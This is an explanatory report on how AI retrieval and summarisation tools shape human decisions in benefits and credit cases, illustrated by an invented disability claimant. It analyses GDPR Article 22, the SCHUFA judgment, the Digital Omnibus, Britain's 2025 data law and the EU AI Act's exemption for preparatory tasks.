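# AI influence on human decisions and the rules that look at who decides

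## How AI shapes a decision that a person makes

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare many decisions that a person then makes. A system may search a file for the relevant pages, summarize them, suggest an outcome or draft the letter announcing it. *Upstream influence* is the effect an AI system has on a decision by shaping what the person sees before judging the case. In automated decision-making, by contrast, the machine's output is the decision. Many legal rules on automated decisions apply only, or mainly, when a machine takes the final step or comes close to it.

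Benefits offices are a good place to study upstream influence because a single fact in a long file can settle a claim, and because British and American agencies have published descriptions of some of their tools.

### One claim, from file to signature

In this invented example, Mr Hale, a former warehouse worker with a spinal injury, applies for a disability benefit for people who cannot repeatedly walk 50 metres. His file grows to 140 pages with letters from him, his doctor and his physiotherapist. The AI tools described are real, but they belong to different agencies in two countries, so his file passes through more AI than any one real file probably would.

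Employment and support allowance is a British benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The magazine Big Issue reported that when someone claims it, a tool at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) compares the health condition they enter with a central list and picks the closest match. Other software then registers the claim, and an agent reviews the case and decides. According to the department's figures in GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*, 87 per cent of matches are correct, and the tool has handled more than 780,000 cases since July 2020. If that rate held throughout, roughly 100,000 claims started out with the wrong condition. DWP stresses that agents do not simply accept the match, and they can spot this kind of mistake fairly easily by comparing the match with the claimant's own words.

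DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025) describes another pair of the department's tools, which scan about 25,000 letters a day. One tool lists people who may be at risk, for instance of suicide, and staff go back to the original letter before they act. This is a simple form of *ranking*, the sorting of cases into those that staff look at first and those that wait. The other tool gives each remaining letter one of nine labels, such as "change of address", so that staff can send it to the right team. DWP says that neither tool influences decisions on entitlement, and neither produces a view on anyone's benefit. But suppose Mr Hale writes to give his new address and adds, lower down, that he has started to fall on the stairs. The label "change of address" fits his letter, but staff may then send it to someone who has no reason to consider the falls.

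In *retrieval*, a system selects the documents or passages that a person, or another model, will read. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) planned a retrieval tool, called IMAGEN, for disability claims. In an inventory of its AI uses, SSA (2024) describes IMAGEN as a way to search medical records and identify relevant clinical content more easily, and also as a foundation for "machine-based decisional guidance". The agency evidently saw search as a first step towards advice. In Mr Hale's case, the search returns his doctor's note on page 12, which records that he can walk 50 metres, but not the physiotherapist's note on page 112, which records that he could not do it a second time that day.

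A language model now writes a summary from the retrieved passages. One line reads "able to walk 50 metres" and links to page 12. The line is accurate and the link works.

*Framing* is the choice of wording, emphasis and order for the same facts. "Able to walk 50 metres, with some pain" and "in pain on walking, and limited to 50 metres" could both come from page 12, but they lead a reader towards different conclusions. Order can matter too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge Amazon products and found that whichever source they read first anchored their opinion. Framing can also shape the question itself. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone decides, for example by turning need into a predicted cost. Mr Hale's summary follows a template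 with a field for walking distance and none for recovery time, so even if the search had found page 112, its content would have had no obvious place in the summary.

The *recommendation* comes next, an output that points to a particular result, in this case refusal. Risk scores serve a similar purpose in other fields. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) discusses one that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to support child welfare screening.

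*Drafting* means writing the decision letter or the reasons behind it. A draft refusal for Mr Hale would cite page 12 and give him little hint that page 112 played no part. AI can also influence the reasons after the official has started writing them. The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which pays for computer projects at US federal agencies, has committed just under $2 million to SSA's systems for disability claims. TMF's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a plan to flag potential issues in decision rationales and give adjudicators feedback in real time. Such upstream influence can improve a decision. In Mr Hale's case, the check might point out that the reasons never deal with the word "repeatedly".

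The caseworker reads the summary, finds that the recommendation follows from it, and signs.

### What a reviewer can catch

Two things can go wrong for a person in the caseworker's position. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If the summary had included the fact that Mr Hale cannot repeat the walk and the system had still recommended refusal, the caseworker would have had everything she needed on her screen to catch the error. A careful caseworker would have noticed the contradiction and rejected the advice, but a careless or hurried one might have accepted it.

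The missing physiotherapist's note is a different problem because she can't discover it by checking the summary carefully. If she clicks the summary's link, she will find that page 12 supports the line. To find the note on page 112, she would have to read a hundred more pages that nothing has prompted her to read.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that a person can oversee a system effectively only with the power to change the result, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Mr Hale's caseworker can overrule the recommendation, is paying attention, and wants to get it right, but she lacks the knowledge, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also say that error detection depends partly on whether the errors are detectable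 at all, and they warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Automation bias and upstream influence are not entirely distinct. Psychologists quoted by Sterz and colleagues describe automation bias as using a machine's output in place of "vigilant information seeking", and a caseworker who never opens the file is arguably doing that. On the other hand, a summary saves time only because people do not read everything behind it. An office that gives its staff summaries therefore leaves them little choice but to rely on them, even if it later blames them for doing so.

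Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people whom the law bars from working with children or vulnerable adults. In *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, Illingworth (2026) examined the official record of a DBS tool that extracts key information from the evidence in each referral made through the online portal. The tool attaches a summary, with citations, when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month, and they make every decision. Automated checks test whether the summary follows from the passages that the search step supplied, but Illingworth points out that none of them tests whether those were the right passages. A summary could therefore miss a whole page and still pass. If that page held the worrying fact, the case may stop there, with nobody inclined to complain.

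The DBS partly foresaw this. Its record lists omissions and over-reliance as risks, and the remedies include mandatory review of the source material and quality sampling. Done properly, these would catch a missing page. Illingworth objects that the remedy for over-reliance amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. Still, the figures work out at three or four cases a day for each caseworker, which may leave time to read the originals. The main unknowns are whether caseworkers do read them and how accurate the tool is, since the DBS has published no accuracy figure.

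### A thousand files

How often caseworkers check the original file can affect how many people are judged on incomplete information. In a hypothetical office, caseworkers decide 1,000 claims with AI summaries, 60 of which omit a fact that would change the outcome. They open the original file in a quarter of cases. Because they can't tell which summaries are faulty, they check only about 15 of the 60 faulty ones. Even if they find the missing fact every time, they decide about 45 claims from incomplete summaries, although a human signed all 1,000 decisions.

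A manager who wants to know whether staff still think for themselves might look at the override rate, the share of cases in which they depart from the AI's recommendation. Suppose that staff reject 65 recommendations because they disagree with the advice on facts that the summary does contain, and that these are all in files with complete summaries. The 15 catches bring the total to 80. Compare that with two other offices, one with a flawless tool and one where nobody ever opens a file:

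| Invented office | Faulty summaries | Caught | People judged on an incomplete file | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless summaries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 6.5% |
| Faulty summaries, nobody opens the file | 60 | 0 | 60 | 65 | 6.5% |
| Faulty summaries, staff open a quarter of files | 60 | 15 | 45 | 80 | 8.0% |

The best and worst offices have the same override rate. The recommendation and the caseworker's own judgment are both based on the summary, so when the summary is incomplete the two tend to agree, and the agreement is counted as a success in the statistics. The rate goes up only when somebody opens a file, and a manager could easily mistake the increase for a sign that the tool has got worse.

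To find the 45, the office has to go around the summary. It could give a sample of complete files to people who have not seen the AI's output, let them decide, and compare the results. That is a *counterfactual test*, a comparison of the decision made with the AI output and the decision that would have been made without it. A cheaper check is to compare a sample of summaries with their sources and count the omissions. Either way the sample has to be big enough. In the British asylum system, experts checked just 0.3 per cent of the AI summaries from April to July 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026). The same share of the invented thousand is three files. With 60 faulty summaries in the pile, a random draw of three would miss all of them about 83 per cent of the time. (A bigger office checking the same share would do better, since what counts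 is the number of files in the sample.)

### Rules about who decides and rules about influence

Whether the law covers Mr Hale's case depends on what triggers its duties. The duties in a *decision-based rule* depend on whether a machine or a person makes the decision. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information and time to reach a different result. A caseworker with an incomplete summary has the authority and perhaps the time, but lacks some of the information.

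British benefits practice follows the same logic. The DWP minister Andrew Western said in an answer of 9 February 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department tells claimants when it may have made an automated decision in their case and how to ask for a human review. Under a rule like that, Mr Hale would hear nothing, because a human has already decided his case. A review by a second person wouldn't help him much either if she worked from the same summary.

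An *influence-based rule* imposes duties that depend on whether, or how much, an AI system affected a decision, regardless of who made it. A modest example is the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools, including the DBS and DWP records. In a ruling on DWP's unpublished records, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says the standard covers tools with a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect. The government's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies* shows that this can include tools used well before a decision is made. Software that turns handwriting into text for an archive is not covered, but the same software may be covered when an agency uses it on application forms, because trouble reading some people's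 handwriting could affect their chances of success.

The example also shows why lawmakers might prefer to ask who decided. The archive and the application form involve identical software, so an official has to consider context and likely effects before knowing whether the rule applies. Finding out who signed is quick, and it identifies a person who can explain the decision, reverse it and take the blame. Santoro applies the same idea to the older model, in which algorithms flagged risks, summarised files or ranked options for officials. He writes that a human reviewer preserved accountability because the judgment stayed in one identifiable place. He thinks this model fails with newer systems that set intermediate goals and act continuously. The thousand files suggest that he overestimates how well human review worked with the older tools. Even a tool that sets no goals and only summarises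 files for a human reader can keep the person who signs from seeing the facts that should have settled the case.

Laws need not follow a single approach. The EU's AI Act can exempt systems that perform only a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching, so it matters a great deal how harmless such tasks are.

### People leave things out too

People influenced decisions in these ways before AI did. Clerks have always prepared files for officials, and a tired clerk could have missed page 112 as easily as a search tool did. People can also slant the information they pass on. In the Amazon experiment, reviews by ordinary customers swayed readers just as AI summaries did, and Wang and colleagues found that only the customer reviews could displace an opinion that participants had already formed. An AI summary that is more complete than the clerk's would be an improvement. It is fair to compare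 the tool with the brief it replaces because few offices had an official who read all 140 pages.

AI differs from a human clerk partly in scale, since one system can prepare every file in an office while a clerk prepares a few a day. Its errors are also more uniform. Different clerks miss different things, so a claimant who is unlucky with one might be lucky with another. But a single model that tends to pass over handwritten notes puts every claimant whose physiotherapist writes by hand at a disadvantage. An engineer can correct the fault everywhere at once, but only after someone finds it.

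The instructions behind an AI summary are harder to see than those a clerk follows, because a colleague can ask the clerk what she left out and why. An AI summary is usually produced from a prompt, a standing text that specifies what the model should include and how to word it. One line in the prompt, such as an instruction to keep medical history brief, can slant thousands of files without appearing in any of them. Illingworth reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has not released the prompt behind its asylum summaries, so claimants and their lawyers cannot check it for such a line.

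## Credit scores and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right against decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the invented case of Mr Hale, a caseworker refused a disability benefit after reading an AI summary that left out the page supporting his claim. Because a human made the decision, the article seems at first not to apply.

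According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, the common understanding was that Article 22 did not apply if a person took the final step in a credit application, even if that person relied heavily on an automatic score. Companies read the article this way for years. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that the score itself can be the decision.

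### The conditions and the exceptions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effect is serious enough.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Under recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the word may include "a measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

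Most of the difficulty in applying Article 22 comes from the word "solely". In the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, processing counts as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators first issued in 2017, a token gesture does not count as intervention. A clerk who glances at the screen and clicks "confirm" therefore does not remove a case from the article, although the Irish wording, taken literally, would allow it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, which Mr Hale's caseworker did not do. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank that surveyed the case law, likewise found that solely automated processing "can sometimes include human involvement".

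*Profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or health. It is only one kind of automated processing, so a system can fall under Article 22 without profiling anyone.

Decisions about benefits rarely fail Article 22's condition about effects, because refusing a benefit changes what a person is legally entitled to. Refusing a loan can have a similarly significant effect.

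If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data or other sensitive data also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

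### Decisions with several stages

All this is easiest to apply when one machine makes one decision. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) identified five complications that arise when a process combines automated and manual stages. The examples below are invented.

- Automation can be selective. A bank's staff read nine in ten loan applications with care, while software refuses the remaining tenth outright. Human involvement looks healthy across the bank as a whole, but the people in that tenth had none.
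- The decision can be hard to locate. Software scores an applicant on Monday, another program sets her interest rate on Tuesday, and a clerk approves the loan on Wednesday. A lawyer could make a case for any of the three days.
- "Significant" could refer to what might happen or to what did. A fraud check runs on 1,000 accounts and freezes one. Perhaps all 1,000 customers were subject to a significant decision, or perhaps only the one with the frozen account was.
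- An early automated step can rule out later outcomes. Software picks 50 of 500 job applicants, and a manager reads those 50 applications conscientiously. Her conscientiousness does nothing for the other 450.
- Attention to the last step can distract from the earlier ones. A lawyer who asks only whether Mr Hale's caseworker thought for herself will find that she did, and may never ask what the search tool returned.

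Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could arrive at clear, fair and consistent interpretations of Article 22 for many realistic cases. Two years later, the CJEU had to identify the decision in a process that involved two companies and a bank employee.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that provides lenders with information about people's creditworthiness. Its software assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to calculate a score that predicts whether that person will, for example, repay a loan.

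A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

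SCHUFA maintained that producing a credit score is a preparatory act and that the bank makes the decision later.

The CJEU rejected that view because it could have left OQ with no company that was both required and able to explain her score. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. On that view, the score is only preparation, so SCHUFA has made no decision and doesn't owe her that information. The bank has made a decision, but not an automated one, because an employee was involved. Even if a court disregarded the employee and treated the bank's refusal as automated, the bank could not explain the score, because it generally does not have the factors and weights. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would use it to circumvent Article 22.

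The Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision. It held that the concept of a decision was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's software produced that result automatically, by profiling, and the effect was significant because the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The bank employee's role does not change this analysis, because the relevant decision already exists by the time she looks at the application.

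The CJEU said little about what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, and it gave no percentage. It took the word from the Wiesbaden court's question and adopted that court's factual finding that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Elsewhere it described the score as playing a "determining role". The finding concerns only refusals, so it apparently does not matter whether a good score reliably gets people a loan.

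This puts a test of influence inside a rule about decisions, which is a little odd because whether SCHUFA makes a decision now depends on what its customers do with the score. If one bank refuses everyone below a certain score and another treats the score as one factor in ten, the same calculation could be a decision when sent to the first bank but not when sent to the second. SCHUFA may not know how a given bank uses the score. But a test based only on SCHUFA's own conduct would have let SCHUFA and a bank divide the work so that neither was responsible.

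The ruling made scores of this kind unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, but it did not make credit scoring in general illegal. It left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a provision of German law could authorise them. That court already had serious doubts, partly because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

### A summary instead of a score

Noguera expects the ruling to affect health, insurance, housing and employment, where organisations also rely heavily, though not solely, on automated output. Most of that output is still a number or a category, but Mr Hale's caseworker had a summary a few paragraphs long. Suppose Mr Hale lives in an EU country and argues that the summary was itself an automated decision.

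He would have some good arguments. The CJEU held that "decision" could cover "a number of acts which may affect the data subject in many ways". A language model wrote the summary without human help, and its description of how far he can walk looks like an evaluation of his health, which would make it profiling. If caseworkers hardly ever open the original file, they surely draw strongly on the summary. There is also a gap in protection rather like OQ's, because the caseworker can explain why she refused someone who can walk 50 metres, but not why the search missed the physiotherapist's note on page 112.

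The agency would answer that the ruling is about a probability value that one company sends to another, and that the CJEU linked its concern about circumvention to a situation with three parties. An agency that runs its own summarising tool fills the roles of both SCHUFA and the bank, so Mr Hale knows whom to ask. The bank also refuses credit when a score falls below some level. "Able to walk 50 metres, with some pain" has no such level, and two sensible caseworkers could read it and disagree about the claim. The caseworker could also consult the whole file, while the bank never had SCHUFA's data. Finally, if a summary is a decision, then search results, translations and the label on a letter might be decisions too, and the agency would need a legal basis under Article 22 for each.

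That last objection is weaker than it looks, because the "draws strongly" test would still exclude most of these things, since results seldom depend on them. The point about the file is fair only to the extent that caseworkers have time to read the file.

Proof is the bigger obstacle for Mr Hale. The Wiesbaden court could point to a pattern in which low scores led to refusals. With a recommendation something similar is possible: in the invented office where nobody opened a file, staff still followed 935 of 1,000 recommendations, which a court might well call "almost all cases". But if the agency deletes the recommendation and keeps the summary, there is no longer anything to count agreement with, even though the caseworker knows exactly as much about Mr Hale as before. Under SCHUFA, then, a summary that comes with a recommendation has a fair chance of counting as a decision, and a bare summary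 probably does not. That is an uncomfortable result, because the bare summary may influence the outcome just as much. (The EU's AI Act has a different test, "material influence" on a decision.)

Mr Hale's lawyer might do better to challenge the caseworker's involvement rather than the summary. If meaningful involvement requires her to consider all the relevant data, and a machine selected the data she considered, perhaps her involvement was not meaningful and the refusal was solely automated. But a court would have to explain why her decision counts as automated if she missed a page because of a search tool, but not if she missed it because she was tired.

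### Courts and regulators after SCHUFA

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public office. The country's employment service had developed a program that estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into three groups, which affected the help they could get. A counsellor made the final decision. The court held that the estimate would still be an automated decision if it largely determined the group, and that the lower court had to establish whether it did. The employment service ran the program for its own use, so the ruling helps Mr Hale against the argument about three parties. It doesn't help him with the lack of a number in his own case, because the Austrian program produced one.

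In February 2025, the CJEU clarified what people can learn about an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she was not creditworthy enough. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a description of every step if she can't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information includes a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

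This kind of explanation would help Mr Hale if he could get it. An account of the data the system used would not mention the physiotherapist's note, and because he knows he sent one, he is much better placed than the caseworker to notice its absence. But the right to an explanation depends on there being an automated decision under Article 22, so he would first have to establish that the summary counts as one.

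The regulators' decisions of 2025 concerned simpler cases in which the software produced a score or an outright refusal. Austria's data protection authority found against the credit agency KSV1870 over an automated score that led to a consumer being denied an electricity contract. Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked.

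### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applied. It also allowed a decision to count as necessary for a contract whether or not a human could have taken it, so an online lender could automate its refusals even if it had staff to handle them.

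The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two forms allow the same decisions, since "not unless" and "only if" are logically equivalent. The form might still matter, because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly. EDRi also criticised the new meaning of "necessary", which did change the substance of the rule. The Commission said its aim was legal certainty.

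The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first took the change out in their February text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a milder amendment from April, which kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. Recital 38 made clear that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without automation. The May draft, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the words "the right not to be subject".

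Some critics thought the Council too lenient towards business, but Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that, across the package as a whole, the Council had cut the statute and added to the recitals, leaving more of the interpretation to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament can start once it has settled its own position. That will probably be in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. The original Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

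The Commission's text and the Council's drafts of spring 2026 would do little about upstream influence. They change when an organisation may make automated decisions, but keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so there would still be disputes over whether a person was involved. The new meaning of "necessary" would not affect Mr Hale either, because he has no contract with the benefits agency.

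### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and has since gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally let machines make significant decisions, provided they inform the people affected and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits, similar to the old ones, still apply to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data such as health data.

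Unlike the EU's text, the Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. That means looking at what happened before the caseworker began to read. But the Act does not make this factor decisive, and "the taking of the decision" seems to refer to the final stage. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

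Under this wording, Mr Hale's caseworker was probably meaningfully involved, since she could have overruled the recommendation and had reasons for not doing so. The European guidelines offer the opposing argument, that someone who sees only what a machine selected can hardly reach a different result. Claimants could raise the same point about the Home Office's asylum summaries. If the argument fails, the result is perverse, because Mr Hale would have had stronger rights if the agency had left the caseworker out and let the software refuse him.

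Ministers could change this without a new Act. Article 22D lets them make regulations describing cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and these could cover a reviewer who has read only an AI summary.

### Duties that apply without an automated decision

Much of the GDPR applies no matter who made the decision. In SCHUFA the CJEU repeated that "any processing of personal data" must comply with the principles in Article 5 and have a legal basis under Article 6. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the general duties of fairness and transparency apply whether or not a decision meets the conditions of Article 22. Searching Mr Hale's file and summarising it are both processing. British law has kept these duties in much the same form.

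Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate and adequate for its purpose. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam scripts, the CJEU held that accuracy and completeness depend on the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. The summary "Able to walk 50 metres" correctly reports what the doctor wrote, but it is incomplete for the purpose of finding out whether Mr Hale can walk that distance repeatedly. Article 16 gives him a right to have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of his own. The organisation must also be able to show that it complies with the principles, so an agency that has never checked its summaries for omissions is in a weak position.

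This may be the best legal argument Mr Hale has, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the caseworker was really in charge. But he can use it only if he knows about the summary. Article 15 entitles him to a copy of his personal data, which should include the summary's factual statements about him but might not include the rest. In *YS* (2014), about applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands, the CJEU held that the facts about an applicant in an official's internal note were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. In *Nowak*, the court later took a broader view and treated an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers as the candidate's data. A draft of the reasons for refusing Mr Hale may or may not count as his personal data.

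The summary may also come too late. The agency has a month to answer a request and can extend that in complex cases, so Mr Hale may well receive the summary after the refusal, when it can support an appeal but can't prevent the mistake. It is also unclear whether the agency has to tell him in advance that it uses AI to prepare files. The specific duty to disclose automated decision-making refers to decisions under Article 22, and requires information about the logic "at least in those cases". It could be argued from this phrase that the duty goes further, but the phrase is weak support for a general duty.

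For people in his position, the Digital Omnibus's less noticed proposal on access requests may matter more than its rewriting of Article 22. The Commission wanted to let organisations reject access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A claimant who wants a summary to challenge a refusal arguably has such a purpose. In its February text, the Council replaced this ground with a narrower one that requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention.

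Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment, before anyone has made a claim, when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35(3)(a) makes an assessment compulsory for "a systematic and extensive evaluation of personal aspects relating to natural persons" if the evaluation is based on automated processing and decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are based on it. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but Article 35(3)(a) omits that word, so the duty applies even when a person makes the final decision. This is close to what this report calls an influence-based rule, and it has been in the GDPR from the start.

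Article 35(3)(b) requires an assessment for large-scale processing of health data, so an agency using disability files would need one even if it argued that a summary is not an "evaluation". The agency has to describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. For a summarising tool, an honest assessment would include how often the search misses a relevant page and how that affects the claimant.

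The weakness of impact assessments is that the agency writes them itself. It need not publish them, and it has to consult the regulator beforehand only if it cannot reduce a high risk. An assessment also gives Mr Hale no right to a new decision. It might lead the agency to fix the search tool before the tool reaches his file, which would help him more than a right of appeal, but only if the agency checks for missing pages.

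Regulators can influence what agencies look for. Each national regulator currently publishes its own list of processing that requires an assessment. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus would replace these 27 lists with a single European one. Under the Council's drafts, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, would write the new list. The Board could explicitly include tools that search or summarise case files for officials.

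## The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, works more like a product safety law than like the GDPR. Most of its duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on whether a machine or a person makes the final decision. The Act can therefore cover tools that only help a caseworker, which Article 22 mostly misses. But it exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions. A system can qualify by performing a *preparatory task*, meaning work that comes before an assessment begins, such as indexing or searching, and it was a search that caused Mr Hale to lose his claim.

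The most detailed guide to this exemption is still a draft. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, and the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act with final authority. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), they will probably still become the benchmark for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act.

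### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, asylum, and justice. Only the particular uses named within each area count, however risky other uses may be. One named use is evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits. If Mr Hale lived in an EU country, this would very probably cover the system that recommended refusing him. (AI in certain regulated products can also be high-risk under a separate rule, which has little to do with upstream influence.) High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users have to meet extra requirements.

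The *provider*, roughly the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, defines the system's purpose through the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents a system such as a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses, even if the provider never mentions benefits claims. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. An agency that adapts a general-purpose model to evaluate claims can also become a provider, with a provider's duties.

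Under paragraph 70 of the draft, human involvement has "no effect" on whether a system falls under Annex III, because it cannot change what the system is for. The European Commission explains why this matters using the example of lie detectors at borders. Even if an officer makes the final decision, the machine's output may influence it considerably, because people over-rely on such output. In SCHUFA, the CJEU had to find that a credit score was a decision before Article 22 of the GDPR could apply, but classification under Annex III requires no such finding.

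Under paragraph 71, a provider may cite the human's role as evidence that the system's own task is only procedural or preparatory. However, the provider cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring a human to be involved.

### The four conditions

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies when the system meets at least one of four conditions.

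**(a) It performs a narrow procedural task.** Recital 53's examples are sorting incoming documents into categories, detecting duplicates and turning unstructured data into structured data. A tool that only labels a letter "change of address" would probably qualify. But the European Commission would not exempt a tool under this condition if it marks documents as "useful" or "less useful". The Commission also gives an example of a visa tool that is exempt, provided it does not hide any documents.

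**(b) It improves the result of a completed human activity.** Correcting the grammar of a finished decision is a simple case. The European Commission would also exempt a tool that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft seems not to address, as long as the tool does not suggest the answers. Such a check could have helped Mr Hale if it had searched the whole file and not just the summary. The American plan to give benefits adjudicators feedback in real time might not meet this condition, because an adjudicator who is still writing has not completed the decision.

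**(c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** Recital 53 mentions a tool that checks a teacher's grading for anomalies. Such a tool may only analyse assessments that people have already completed, and it must not change them without proper human review. The European Commission takes proper review to mean going back to the material behind the original assessment as well as reading the tool's output. A benefits office could use such a tool to check whether refusals rose after it introduced AI summaries.

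**(d) The AI system performs a preparatory task.** Recital 53 mentions indexing, searching, processing and linking. The output's possible impact on the assessment that follows should be very low.

It is not entirely clear how the conditions relate to the general test of harm. In paragraph 88, the European Commission writes that there is no separate assessment of risk, so a system that meets one condition may be exempt even though "certain risks might remain". But it also requires the conditions to be read narrowly, in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the outcome. If a search tool harmed someone, both the provider and the claimant would quote this paragraph to support their case.

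### Material influence and distance from the decision

Under recital 53, a system has no material influence if it does not affect "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making, whether human or automated". On a literal reading, the search tool in Mr Hale's case did have a material influence, because the physiotherapist's note on page 112 was part of the substance of his claim and the caseworker would have decided differently if she had read it. Yet the same recital gives searching as an example of a harmless preparatory task.

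The two can be partly reconciled. The European Commission explains that preparatory tasks add structure to the material without assessing it. That is true of an index that keeps all 140 pages available, but less true of a search that passes eight pages to a language model, whose summary is all a busy caseworker will read.

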